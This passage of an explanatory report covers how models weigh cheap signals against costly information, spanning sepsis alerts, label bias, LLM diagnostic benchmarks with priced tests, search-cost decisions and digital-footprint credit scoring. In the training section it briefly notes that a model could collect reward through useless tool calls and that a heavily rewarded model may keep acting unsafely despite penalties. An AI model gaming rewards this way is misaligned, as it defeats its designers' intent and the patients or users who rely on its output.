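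Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of counting only early predictions. AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate order. A measure of precision rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure rises when sepsis is more common, so the lactate comparison probably involved sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart. The drop in AUROC may therefore have little to do with losing information about doctors' suspicions.

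Delayed test results still limit the new version. In the first hour of a visit, its scores are unreliable without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues discarded first-hour scores for patients whose count had not come back. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the good results leave out patients who developed sepsis before the results of this basic blood test were available.

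A model with a high AUROC per patient can still raise many false alarms, because it scores each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned second version and found an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues' tuned versions had higher AUROCs per prediction, from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon.

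It is less clear whether the alerts help patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that 1.21% of inpatients died after one health system switched on Epic's alerts, compared with an expected 1.82%. Sepsis was also less common in that period, and the study had no comparison hospital, so something other than the model may explain the lower death rate.

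### When a doctor's suspicion is enough

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the traces of doctors' decisions as noise. A doctor's suspicion is information, and the best model used both the result and the timing for 127 of 210 tests. A hospital can use a model that infers suspicion from the record to decide which of 40 patients with pending cultures a specialist should see first, because someone is already reviewing those patients and the model only has to put them in a sensible order.

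If a model is meant to warn of sepsis before anyone suspects it, the model can't use test orders that nobody has placed yet. Only its predictions from before the first order are evidence that it can warn that early.

Even a ranking works only while ordering habits stay the same. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that these habits vary between countries and may depend on how comfortable a doctor is with uncertainty. They can also change within one hospital. A US quality measure rewards early treatment of sepsis. If it leads doctors to order cultures on weaker suspicion, a culture order becomes weaker evidence of infection. The alerts may have the same effect.

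### Medical bills as a measure of need

Doctors' decisions can also affect the labels that a model learns from. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires both a culture and antibiotics. A computer can apply this definition to thousands of records, though having physicians review each chart is more reliable. But the definition counts a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed as not having sepsis, so a model that flagged that patient would be scored as wrong.

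The best-known case of an easily obtained label comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a model that helped choose patients with high health needs for a care-management program. Need is hard to measure, so the model predicted health spending, which insurance claims already recorded.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) recount in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that the model predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. But at the same risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions, because unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

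Mhasawade and colleagues reproduced the pattern using synthetic data on 48,784 patient-years that Obermeyer's team had released. They first trained a model to predict spending without race as an input. At the score where patients are considered for enrollment, Black patients had lower spending but more chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers added race as an input, the spending gap at that score disappeared, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. The model now predicted the lower spending on Black patients more accurately, which made it a worse measure of need.

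Mhasawade and colleagues tested a different target only in simulations, where they knew the true outcome. When they trained on a biased proxy, the same score meant different true risks in the two groups, but with an unbiased proxy it meant the same risk. This supports replacing the target, but the simulations don't show how many more Black patients a real program would enroll.

The cost of obtaining data also only partly explains the original choice of spending as the label. Spending was cheaper to obtain than a medical assessment of every patient, but the same dataset included the number of chronic conditions, a better label that was available for little extra effort. That count is imperfect too, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their count suggests.

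### Results exist only for patients whom doctors tested

Sicker patients also have more test results on record. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in class four of a standard illness scale had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class one, the healthiest.

This is a problem when using old records to evaluate a new test-ordering policy, such as the AFA policies described earlier. If the policy asks for a test that the doctor never ordered, the record contains no result. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) shows that two common workarounds give biased answers. One fills in an average value, and the other blocks the request and makes the policy choose something else, without correcting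 for the change.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with chest pain, 500 with severe cases and 500 with mild ones. Doctors order a troponin test for 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. A new policy would test everyone. When the system has the test result, it misdiagnoses 2% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones.

- The records contain results for 450 severe cases, with 9 errors, and 50 mild cases, with 5 errors. The apparent error rate is 14 in 500, or 2.8%.
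- In use, the policy would make 10 errors among the severe cases and 50 among the mild ones. The true error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%.

The standard correction, *inverse probability weighting*, gives each tested patient a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a doctor would have tested them. Each tested mild case then counts as ten patients. The weighted errors are 9 ÷ 0.9 + 5 ÷ 0.1 = 60 in 1,000, which is the right answer.

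Policies that order several tests in sequence are harder to evaluate, because a simple version of this correction can use only patients whose doctors made the same choices as the policy. Von Kleist and colleagues propose a *semi-offline* method that uses more of the data. The policy moves through each old record step by step, and the method blocks any request for a test that has no result there. The flawed workaround also blocks these requests, but the semi-offline method then corrects for the blocking with weights, a model of future costs, or both. The version that uses both gives the right answer with enough data even if one of the two is wrong.

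The method assumes that taking a test doesn't change the patient's underlying condition and that doctors based their orders only on information in the record. It also needs enough tested patients of each relevant kind, since weighting can't make up for a group that doctors never tested.

Agniel and colleagues' findings cast doubt on the second assumption, because test orders seem to predict survival partly through impressions that nobody wrote down. If doctors in the example tested the mild cases who looked pale, those 50 patients would not represent the other 450, and counting each of them ten times would multiply the mistake. Von Kleist and colleagues show that methods for missing data can still work here, as long as the tests don't affect the patient. Some do, such as an invasive heart scan that can cause bleeding. If both assumptions fail, a hospital can't in general use old records to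 work out how the new policy would perform, however many records it has.

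## Language models that pay for tests, searches and checks

Old hospital records lack the results of tests that nobody ordered. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, a benchmark for language models that fills such gaps with invented results. It simulates 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model under test starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

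A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. At first, it replied "Not Available" if the file had no result for a test. This reply hinted that the test did not lead to the diagnosis, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper make up a result consistent with the rest of the case instead. Invented results could also give away the diagnosis, because it is in the gatekeeper's file. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and found none that gave it away.

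Test prices come from a large US health system. Each visit costs a flat $300 and covers all the questions the model asks before it next orders a test. A third model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

Nori and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since replaced. They also built MAI-DxO, an orchestrator in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that best separate them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

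The orchestrator has five modes. It can answer at once from the opening summary, or ask questions but order no tests, at the price of one visit. In budgeted mode, it sees the estimated price of each order and can cancel it. The fourth mode has no budget, and the fifth combines several independent panels. These are the main results, with o3 as the model behind the orchestrator:

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
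|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Orchestrator, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o spent about a third as much as o3 and was right far less often. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' low spending a false economy, because these models considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. But cost pressure can't explain this, because the off-the-shelf models were told to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and their instructions didn't mention prices.

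Even without a budget, the orchestrator spent 40% less than o3 alone and was slightly more accurate, so a lot of o3's spending must have been wasted. Adding a budget halved the orchestrator's spending and lowered its accuracy by two percentage points, or about six of the 304 cases. Tighter budgets reduced accuracy further.

Some of the remaining cost came from ordering tests together to save time. On the 56 newest cases, Nori and colleagues compared an orchestrator that could order several tests at once with one that made one request at a time. Both were right 83.9% of the time, but the first spent $5,084 per case and the second $3,991. Waiting for each result lets the orchestrator skip tests that are no longer needed, but in a real hospital it would also make the patient wait longer.

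### When the cause is the cheap feature

In one SDBench case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had been poisoned by swallowing hand sanitizer. Off-the-shelf o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator considered exposure to toxins in the hospital from the start and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted swallowing it, a test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the case cost $795.

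In this case the causal feature was cheap to observe, while the expensive scans could show only effects on the brain. A system that saved money by asking questions first would have moved closer to the cause. o3 could have asked the same question for the same fee but didn't, so price does not explain its mistake.

Nori and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a question can replace a scan. The journal publishes its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition. The benchmark therefore can't measure false alarms, which are one of the main harms of ordering too many tests. It is also unclear whether the orchestrator's savings would carry over to ordinary patients.

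Some later work includes people without the disease in question. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) describes a language-model agent that orders tests for Alzheimer's disease. The agent correctly recognized 93% of people with normal cognition and spent $50 per person on average. ACTMED, an older active-acquisition method, spent about 60 times as much and had a macro-F1 more than nine points lower. *GraphDx* (2026) added explicit cost planning to three language models, which raised their diagnostic success from 50–68% to 79–93% and cut test costs by 20–54%. In both studies, the cheaper system was also more accurate.

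### Ten models with the same price list

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that uses ordinary emergency patients instead of published puzzles. It draws on 9,302 visits for chest pain in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that Bingham used. The causes range from heart attacks to sore muscles, but all the patients were ill enough to be admitted. Medical history and physical examination are free. An electrocardiogram costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a CT angiogram, a scan of the blood vessels, $281.

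The researchers ran ten open-weight models on 400 of the visits. All ten saw the same prices and the same instruction to prefer the cheapest test that would separate the leading diagnoses. To find out how well each model chose its tests, the researchers also scored it when it had to answer from the opening information alone, and when it received the whole record at once. The difference between these two scores is the most that the model could gain from evidence. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

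| Model | Median cost | Share of the possible gain achieved | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | $105 | 74% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $374 | 64% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | $341 | 27% | 35.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B spent the least on tests and was the most accurate of the ten models, though it was right only about half the time. Ordering every test on record would have cost $608 on average. Six models spent between $500 and $610 on average, and none of them reached 50% accuracy. All ten had the same price list, so prices can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B economized when most of the others did not.

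Part of the spending went on tests that the hospital had never run. Wu and colleagues charged the model for these requests but told it that no result existed. The requests accounted for 32% to 84% of spending, depending on the model. The cost figures therefore partly measure how well a model guesses which tests the doctors ordered. Without these charges, Qwen3.8-27B is still the cheapest, but by a smaller margin.

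Some of the wrong diagnoses come close to the pattern this report describes, because models often relied on a single test value. When troponin was normal, for example, they ruled out a heart problem and never ordered the angiogram that would have revealed a blood clot in the lungs or a tear in the aorta. Qwen3.8-27B spent a median of $193 per patient with a tear or bulge in the aorta. An angiogram alone costs $281, so the model must have skipped it for at least half of these patients. The most accurate model also missed more time-critical diagnoses than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

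So a $45 blood test was replacing a $281 scan, but it's hard to tell whether price was the reason, because Wu and colleagues did not vary the prices. In missed heart attacks, models also stopped after about one troponin value, even though three were available and another draw was cheap. In 45% of all failures, the same model was still wrong when it had the entire record for free.

Stronger models also lose accuracy when they have to request evidence. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on records from general practice. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of seven percentage points when the models had to order tests instead of receiving all the results up front. In one comparison from *KlinikeBench* (2026), which includes still newer models, Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 86% of tasks but used all the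 required tools in only 54%, so it was often right without all the required checks.

### When not searching earns more

Question answering with one optional search is simple enough to work out the best policy exactly, whereas diagnosis has too many possible tests. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The model could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. A correct answer scored 1 point without a search and γ points after one, with γ below 1, and a wrong answer scored 0.

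The best policy follows from comparing the expected points:

> Search if γ × (accuracy after searching) ≥ (accuracy of answering directly).

This is the rule for buying a feature again, except that the price is a percentage of the reward instead of a fixed amount. Ding and colleagues drew a new γ between 0.1 and 0.65 for each of 1,000 questions, with the following results:

| Strategy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
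|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model answers without reasoning first | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model reasons first | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model reasons first, with explicit probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Always searching more than doubled accuracy compared with never searching, but it produced slightly less reward. The average γ was about 0.375, so searching reduced the value of a correct answer by more than 60%. With a penalty this large, a system can answer three out of four questions wrong and still be doing what its designer asked for.

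The break-even point is 0.226 ÷ 0.578, or a γ of about 0.39. A system that ignored the question and searched whenever γ was above 0.39 would score about 0.26 on average, more than either fixed strategy and more than the model without reasoning. Using γ alone would therefore achieve about half of the improvement over never searching that the best strategy in the table achieved. Doing better requires telling easy questions from hard ones.

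Real searches are rarely this expensive. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) lists July 2026 prices of $5 to $14 per 1,000 web searches. Even at the top price of 1.4 cents per search, a γ of 0.375 would make sense only if a correct answer were worth about 2.2 cents. A γ this low is easier to justify if it represents delay, such as a customer waiting on the phone.

### Two opposite errors from bad confidence estimates

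To apply the rule, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right without searching. If γ is 0.5 and searching gives the right answer 58% of the time, the expected value of searching is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29.

- A model has a 10% chance of being right from memory but estimates 80%. It answers directly and earns 0.10 on average instead of 0.29.
- Another model has a 70% chance of being right but estimates 20%. It searches and earns 0.29 instead of 0.70.

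The first model relies too much on the cheap source, while the second buys information it doesn't need. The price is the same for both, so someone who saw only the first model might wrongly blame its overreliance on the cost of searching.

Ding and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of this gap must have been overconfidence, because an accuracy of 22.6% leaves little room for underconfidence. The researchers then used past questions to replace each stated confidence level with the model's actual accuracy at that level. For example, if the model had been right on 30% of the questions where its stated confidence was 90%, they would replace 90% with 30%. This reduced the average gap to 0.029.

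Putting the corrected probability in the prompt made the model's searches follow γ much more closely, with more searches when the penalty for searching was small and fewer when it was large. The model searched slightly more overall, but the correction mainly changed which questions it searched for. The reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In a simpler puzzle, Qwen3-8B could do the arithmetic but needed to be given the probabilities. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the model can either guess or pay to check a box first. It followed the best strategy 94% of the time with the probabilities in the prompt and 23% of the time without them. It also needed to reason before acting, since with reasoning switched off it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, even with the probabilities.

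Overconfidence doesn't always reduce searching, either. Without reasoning, the model searched for almost every question despite its high stated confidence. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly found that models given a tool's price and their remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the price rose. A designer can't assume that a price in the prompt will have much effect.

An outside rule can make the decision instead. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models in which one waits for a message from a helper before answering, which delays the answer. Their system skips the message if the first model's confidence is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the system compares answers with and without the message on a sample of questions. It accepts a threshold only if a statistical test indicates that the message would change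 at most 5% of the answers given without it.

In four settings where messages helped, this system skipped 59–80% of them and kept an estimated 76–95% of the gain in accuracy. It doesn't need correct answers for the sample, because it checks only whether the two answers agree. For some tasks, such as grade-school math problems, no threshold passed the test, so the system kept waiting for every message. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the sample, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

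### Trained agents that always tested first

The second task in *Calibrate-Then-Act* includes a cheap correlate by design, the filename. The model has to write code that reads a data file whose format it can't see directly. A filename containing "tsv", for instance, makes it more likely that tabs separate the columns. The format has three unknown properties, and the best guess from the filename is right about 67% of the time for each. The model can pay for a test that reveals one property, or pay to run its code and see whether it works.

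Whether to trust the filename depends on the two penalties. If the three guesses are independent, all of them are right about 30% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67). Each test multiplies the final reward by 0.8. If the code fails, the model runs all three tests and tries again.

| Strategy | Running code multiplies the reward by 0.89 | Running code multiplies the reward by 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Run all three tests, then the code | 0.46 | 0.21 |
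| Trust the filename and run the code | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The model should test first if running code takes a lot of resources. Otherwise, it should rely on the filename, because a wrong guess wastes little.

Ding and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning with these discounts in the reward. The trained model always ran at least one test before its first attempt, whatever the discounts were. It did so even when guessing from the filename would have earned more reward, which is the opposite of drifting toward the easily observed cue.

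Training reduced the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7%, and increased the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. But the model didn't learn when to skip testing altogether. Ding and colleagues suggest that it could not learn the link between filenames and formats from the reward alone.

The researchers then trained a small separate model to predict the format from the filename, and gave its probabilities to the agent. With these, the agent sometimes ran its code first, and did so more often when the penalty for running code was low. The reward rose 3.5% to 0.268. The improvement was statistically significant only at the two settings where the penalty for running code was lowest relative to the penalty for testing, which makes sense because testing first is usually right at the other settings.

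An agent given confident but wrong probabilities for the format did worse than one given no information from the filename. When Ding and colleagues swapped the likely and unlikely formats and assigned 95% confidence to the wrong ones, the reward fell to 0.203, compared with 0.251 when the probabilities favored no format. The same could happen if a company changed how it names files and the agent kept using the old probabilities.

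Even then, accuracy was 94.4%, because code that fails usually produces an error and the agent can try again, whereas a wrong diagnosis gives no such immediate feedback.

### Evidence from sources with different prices

In the examples so far, every search costs the same. Real sources range from free encyclopedias to paywalled journals, and *Paying to Know* (2026) describes hypothetical markets where shopping agents would buy individual facts about a product, each at its own price. When prices differ, an agent has to decide which source to buy from as well as whether to buy.

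*When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 113 million web passages. Passages from open community sites such as Wikipedia were free, those from ordinary web pages cost 1 unit, and those from professional or restricted sources cost 4. For medical questions, the researchers added textbooks at the highest price.

They first tried fixed rules, such as choosing the most relevant passages that fit the budget. Larger budgets did not reliably improve scores. On one set of medical questions, the score for this rule fell from 84 to 79 as the budget rose from 5 to 30 units. Each test had only 100 questions, and the scores have margins of error of roughly seven to ten points, so drops like this may be due to chance.

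They then let two language models of similar size choose what to buy, with up to 20 units per question. The score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Model | Questions | Average spending | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General | 0.50 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 13.47 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medical exam | 5.08 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical exam | 18.39 | 60.0 |

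Given the same prices and instructions, Llama-3.1-8B spent 27 times as much as Qwen3-8B on general questions. When the budget rose to 30 units, Llama-3.1-8B's spending on medical questions rose to 27.01 but its score fell to 56, while Qwen3-8B spent about the same. As in the chest-pain experiment, spending depended more on the model than on the prices.

Qwen3-8B bought mostly expensive passages for medical questions and mostly free ones for general questions. On medical questions it bought 1.28 passages on average for 5.08 units, or almost 4 units each, so nearly all of them came from the most expensive tier. On general questions it paid about 0.2 units per passage. It did less well on questions that require combining facts from several passages, scoring 30.3 after spending only 1.38 units, while the best fixed rule scored 40.9. The researchers think these questions call for better search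 queries, which their agent could not write, so buying more passages might not have helped.

The prices are uncertain. A language model assigned them to the 20,000 most common websites, which cover 73% of the passages. The rest got random prices in the same proportions, so a high price carried no information about the source for about a quarter of the collection.

### Penalties for searching during training

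A designer can also penalize searches during training to encourage the model to search less. *LightSearcher* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only accuracy tends to produce too many searches, because models search more to make sure the answer is correct. The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed amount per search from the reward, which is the same as the cost penalty λ.

*SAAS* (2026) argues against a uniform search penalty because questions differ in how much searching they need. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each search deducts 0.1 points, and a question takes five searches that would raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 65%. The searches would add an average of 0.45 points but incur a penalty of 0.5, so training would teach the model to guess.

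The alternative in *SAAS* first sorts questions by whether the model can answer them unaided. It penalizes every search on questions the model can answer, and on the rest it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt. In the example, the five necessary searches would carry no penalty and a sixth would carry a penalty of 0.1.

The new *SAAS* penalty discourages unnecessary searches but doesn't penalize necessary ones. If every search really does warrant a 0.1-point deduction, the model that guesses is following the right policy, and one trained with the *SAAS* penalty searches more than the value of its answers justifies. Leaving necessary searches unpenalized is reasonable when a search costs a cent or so and wrong answers are expensive.

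If penalties are based on the fewest searches, one lucky guess could push a model toward relying on memory for a question it doesn't know. *LightSearcher* records the smallest number of searches that has ever produced a correct answer to each training question. If the model once guessed correctly without searching, that number would be zero, and later attempts would lose points for looking up the answer.

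*LexiHorizon* (2026) does the reverse and gives the model a bonus for each tool call, because finding a document by keyword can take many attempts. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls, and the model receives it only if its answer earns some credit. Without that condition, the model could collect points by making useless calls.

The effect of cost-aware training on accuracy is clearest in medical diagnosis. *CDPR* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to weigh the cost of each examination. The model had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average cost of the systems compared. But on the hardest set of cases it was right 30.1% of the time, while a larger model that ordered more tests was right 34.2% of the time. *CDPR* attributes this gap to complex cases in which the diagnosis depends on combining many examinations, though the difference in model size may also explain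 some of it.

Training can also make a model spend more on tests and use the money better. In *MedAction* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on 100 hard cases from 46% to 70%, while the average cost of its tests rose from $841 to $1,011. The trained model had spent less than the original at each of the first four steps, but it kept investigating for longer. OpenAI's o3-mini spent an average of $1,162 on the same cases and got 62% right.

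The size of the penalty matters as much as its form. Chen and colleagues warn that if the reward for a correct diagnosis is large enough, a model will keep behaving unsafely despite the penalty. A penalty that is too large can cause the collapse seen in some AFA policies. Chen and colleagues prefer to set a separate limit on each kind of cost and raise its penalty during training while the model exceeds the limit. In their experiments this worked better than training without limits, but the model still made too many unsafe decisions for clinical use.

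## Credit scoring from device and browser data

When a customer asks to pay later at an online shop, the shop has a few seconds to decide whether to lend. It can see the customer's device, email provider, typing errors and time of purchase at almost no cost, but getting proof of income or a bank statement takes much longer.

The German furniture shop that Berg and colleagues studied decides whether to offer payment by invoice after the customer has filled the basket. It makes the offer unless it predicts a default rate above 10%, a limit based on its profit margins. Customers it turns down can still pay upfront.

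### What a slow check would cost

About 85% of customers who can pay by invoice complete their purchase, compared with 45% of those who can't. Berg and colleagues warn that these figures are only descriptive, since the shop refuses invoices to customers who look risky and who may differ in other ways. Still, they allow a rough estimate of the sales the shop would lose if it had to withdraw the invoice option during a slow check.

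In this example, 100 customers each place a €320 order. The seller makes a 5% profit per sale before defaults, 2.5% of customers default, and the seller loses 70% on each default. These figures are close to those in the researchers' profit estimate.

- If the shop offers everyone an invoice without any check, it makes 85 sales and earns €1,360. Defaults cost it €476, which leaves €884.
- If everyone has to pay upfront, it makes 45 sales and earns €720, with no defaults.

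So even a check that caught every defaulter could lose money if it drove away as many customers as losing the invoice option does. The result reverses if profit per sale is below about 3.7%, so a shop with thin margins might prefer to wait.

Surveys also suggest that applicants dislike extra steps. Berg and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Crosman that half of applicants find it too much trouble to type in a bank account number when applying for a loan on a smartphone. But people who complain about a form may still fill it out, so the survey doesn't show how many applications a lender would lose.

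### Ten signals from one visit

The shop's "digital footprint" consists of ten variables that any website can collect. Berg and colleagues compared them with default among 254,819 purchases by customers who also had a credit bureau score. A customer counted as defaulting if the shop passed the unpaid bill to a debt collector after three reminders. Only 0.94% did, but the rate varied a lot with the footprint:

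| Signal | Lower-risk value | Default rate | Higher-risk value | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer | 0.74% | Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Email provider | T-Online | 0.51% | Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Time of purchase | 6 p.m. to midnight | 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Route to the shop | Affiliate, such as a price-comparison site | 0.64% | Paid advertisement | 1.11% |
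| Name and address | Normal capitals | 0.84% | Some or all in lowercase | 2.14% |
| Email address | Correct at first attempt | 0.88% | Contains an error | 5.09% |

An error in the email address is the most striking signal, but only about 1.4% of customers made one. These customers account for roughly 7% of defaults, although almost 95% of them paid.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the same measure as AUROC in the sepsis studies, here the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer. They also trained the models on the first five months of data and tested them on purchases made about half a year later:

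| Model | AUC on all purchases | AUC on later purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 0.683 | 0.691 |
| Digital footprint | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.736 | 0.739 |

The footprint's small lead over the bureau score is significant only at the 10% level and almost disappears on later purchases, so it's safer to call the two equally accurate. Even that is remarkable, because the bureau score draws on loans, credit cards and past payments, while the footprint comes from a single website visit.

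### More than a stand-in for income

Like phone type, a person's email provider may stand in for income. T-Online, for example, gives email addresses only to customers who buy its internet or phone packages, and those customers tend to be wealthier.

Most of the signal seems to come from variables other than proxies for income. Berg and colleagues split the variables into those that plausibly reflect income (the device, the operating system and whether the email service is a paid one) and all the others. The income group alone had an AUC of 0.610, and the others had 0.674. Removing the income group from the full set lowered the AUC by 0.022, while removing the others lowered it by 0.085. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of variables in the second group, not to each one being more informative.

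They suggest that some of these other variables reflect character. Someone who shops at 3 a.m. or clicks on an advertisement may be buying on impulse, and someone who compares prices may be more careful with money. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the researchers had no financial or psychological data on the customers. Fraud explains little of the pattern, since excluding fraudulent orders lowered the footprint's AUC only from 0.696 to 0.691.

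### Whether the footprint replaced the credit score

Berg and colleagues found that the footprint and the bureau score complement each other. The correlation between them is only about 10%, and a model with both is clearly more accurate than a model with either alone. A shop that stopped paying for bureau scores would therefore lose accuracy.

Their results also let us estimate how much less the score adds when a shop already has the footprint. For each model they report a pseudo-R², which normally measures how far a model reduces log loss compared with predicting the average default rate for everyone. The pseudo-R² is 2.44% for the score alone, 5.24% for the footprint alone and 7.17% for the two together. Adding the score to the footprint therefore raises the pseudo-R² by 1.93 percentage points, which is 79% of what the score contributes on its own.

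By the rule for buying a feature, the free signals reduce the value of a score by about a fifth. The shop would therefore stop buying scores only if the price was already close to the most it was willing to pay.

The shop started buying more credit scores on October 19, 2015, the day it introduced the footprint. Until then, it had generally used the scores only for orders above €1,100. It now began using them for orders between €100 and €1,100 as well. It had been accepting almost everyone in this range as an experiment, so it may have bought the extra scores because it had decided to be stricter, rather than because of the footprint.

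The change also shows what the footprint was worth to a lender that already had scores. Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before and after it:

| Orders | What the shop added | Default rate | Customers offered an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly €100 to €1,100 | Score and footprint | 2.54% → 1.19% | 96.7% → 90.1% |
| Mostly above €1,100 | Footprint only | 3.62% → 2.33% | 39.0% → 40.1% |

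In the second group, defaults fell by about a third while slightly more customers got credit. The improvement came from customers with low scores or none, and customers with high scores defaulted as rarely as before. Defaults did not fall similarly in the same weeks a year later, so the season is unlikely to explain the drop.

Cost is a more plausible reason for relying on cheap signals when orders are small. The shop doesn't request the score for orders up to €100. At the default rate and loss used in the earlier calculation, the expected loss is €1.40 on an order of €80 and €19.25 on one of €1,100. Even a perfect check couldn't save more than the expected loss, so a cutoff makes sense, though whether €100 is the right one depends on what the bureau charges.

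The furniture shop didn't use proof of income, so its history can't show whether instant signals displace it. It shows only that one lender kept paying for a useful second source after it acquired a free one. A direct test would need a lender that stopped asking for payslips once it had an instant score, with records of its losses before and after.

### Borrowers with low scores who repay

Better predictions also change who gets a loan. *Invisible Primes*, by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, studies Upstart, a US personal loan platform that adds education and job history to the usual credit data. Upstart provided the study's data, and Carmichael works there.

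The researchers compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that did not use its alternative data. Upstart had developed this model in coordination with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The traditional model would have rejected 70% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 whom Upstart funded. The two models approved applicants with scores above 740 at similar rates. People with short credit histories, advanced degrees and salaried jobs gained the most.

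Di Maggio and colleagues call the borrowers who benefited most "invisible primes" because they have low credit scores but are unlikely to default. Loans to people with low scores earned Upstart no less than its other loans. Both the alternative variables and the more sophisticated algorithm mattered, since adding the variables to the traditional model led it to fund significantly more applicants with low scores.

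They found that among the loans Upstart funded, credit scores below 700 had no relation to default. This could be because the score is uninformative in that range, or because Upstart accepted low-scoring applicants only when everything else looked good. Such selection would produce the same pattern even if the score predicted default well among all applicants. A similar problem affects hospital records that contain results only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

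Upstart is also a weak example of cheap correlates displacing better information, because a person's job is much more directly related to their income than their phone is. The platform kept some conventional checks and automatically rejected anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 50%. Its results support using more kinds of information, but they don't show that browser data can replace proof of income.

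### Signals that borrowers can fake

A borrower who learns how a lender's score works may try to improve it. Typing a name with capital letters is free, while buying an iPhone costs several hundred euros. In the German data, the variables that cost no money to change also contributed most to accuracy. Some of these changes would still take effort or self-discipline, such as never clicking on an advertisement.

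There was no sign of such gaming at the furniture shop, where the footprint predicted about as well in the later months as in the earlier ones. But *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's approval rules over several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

In their Kenya experiment, the researchers measured the cost of faking and built it into the model. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so their app paid participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if they used their phones like a certain type of person, such as someone with a high income.

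The model assumes that each additional fake action is harder than the last, so that x extra actions cost ½ × c × x², where c measures how hard the behavior is to fake. People continue until the next action costs as much as it pays, which gives:

> Extra actions = payment per action ÷ c

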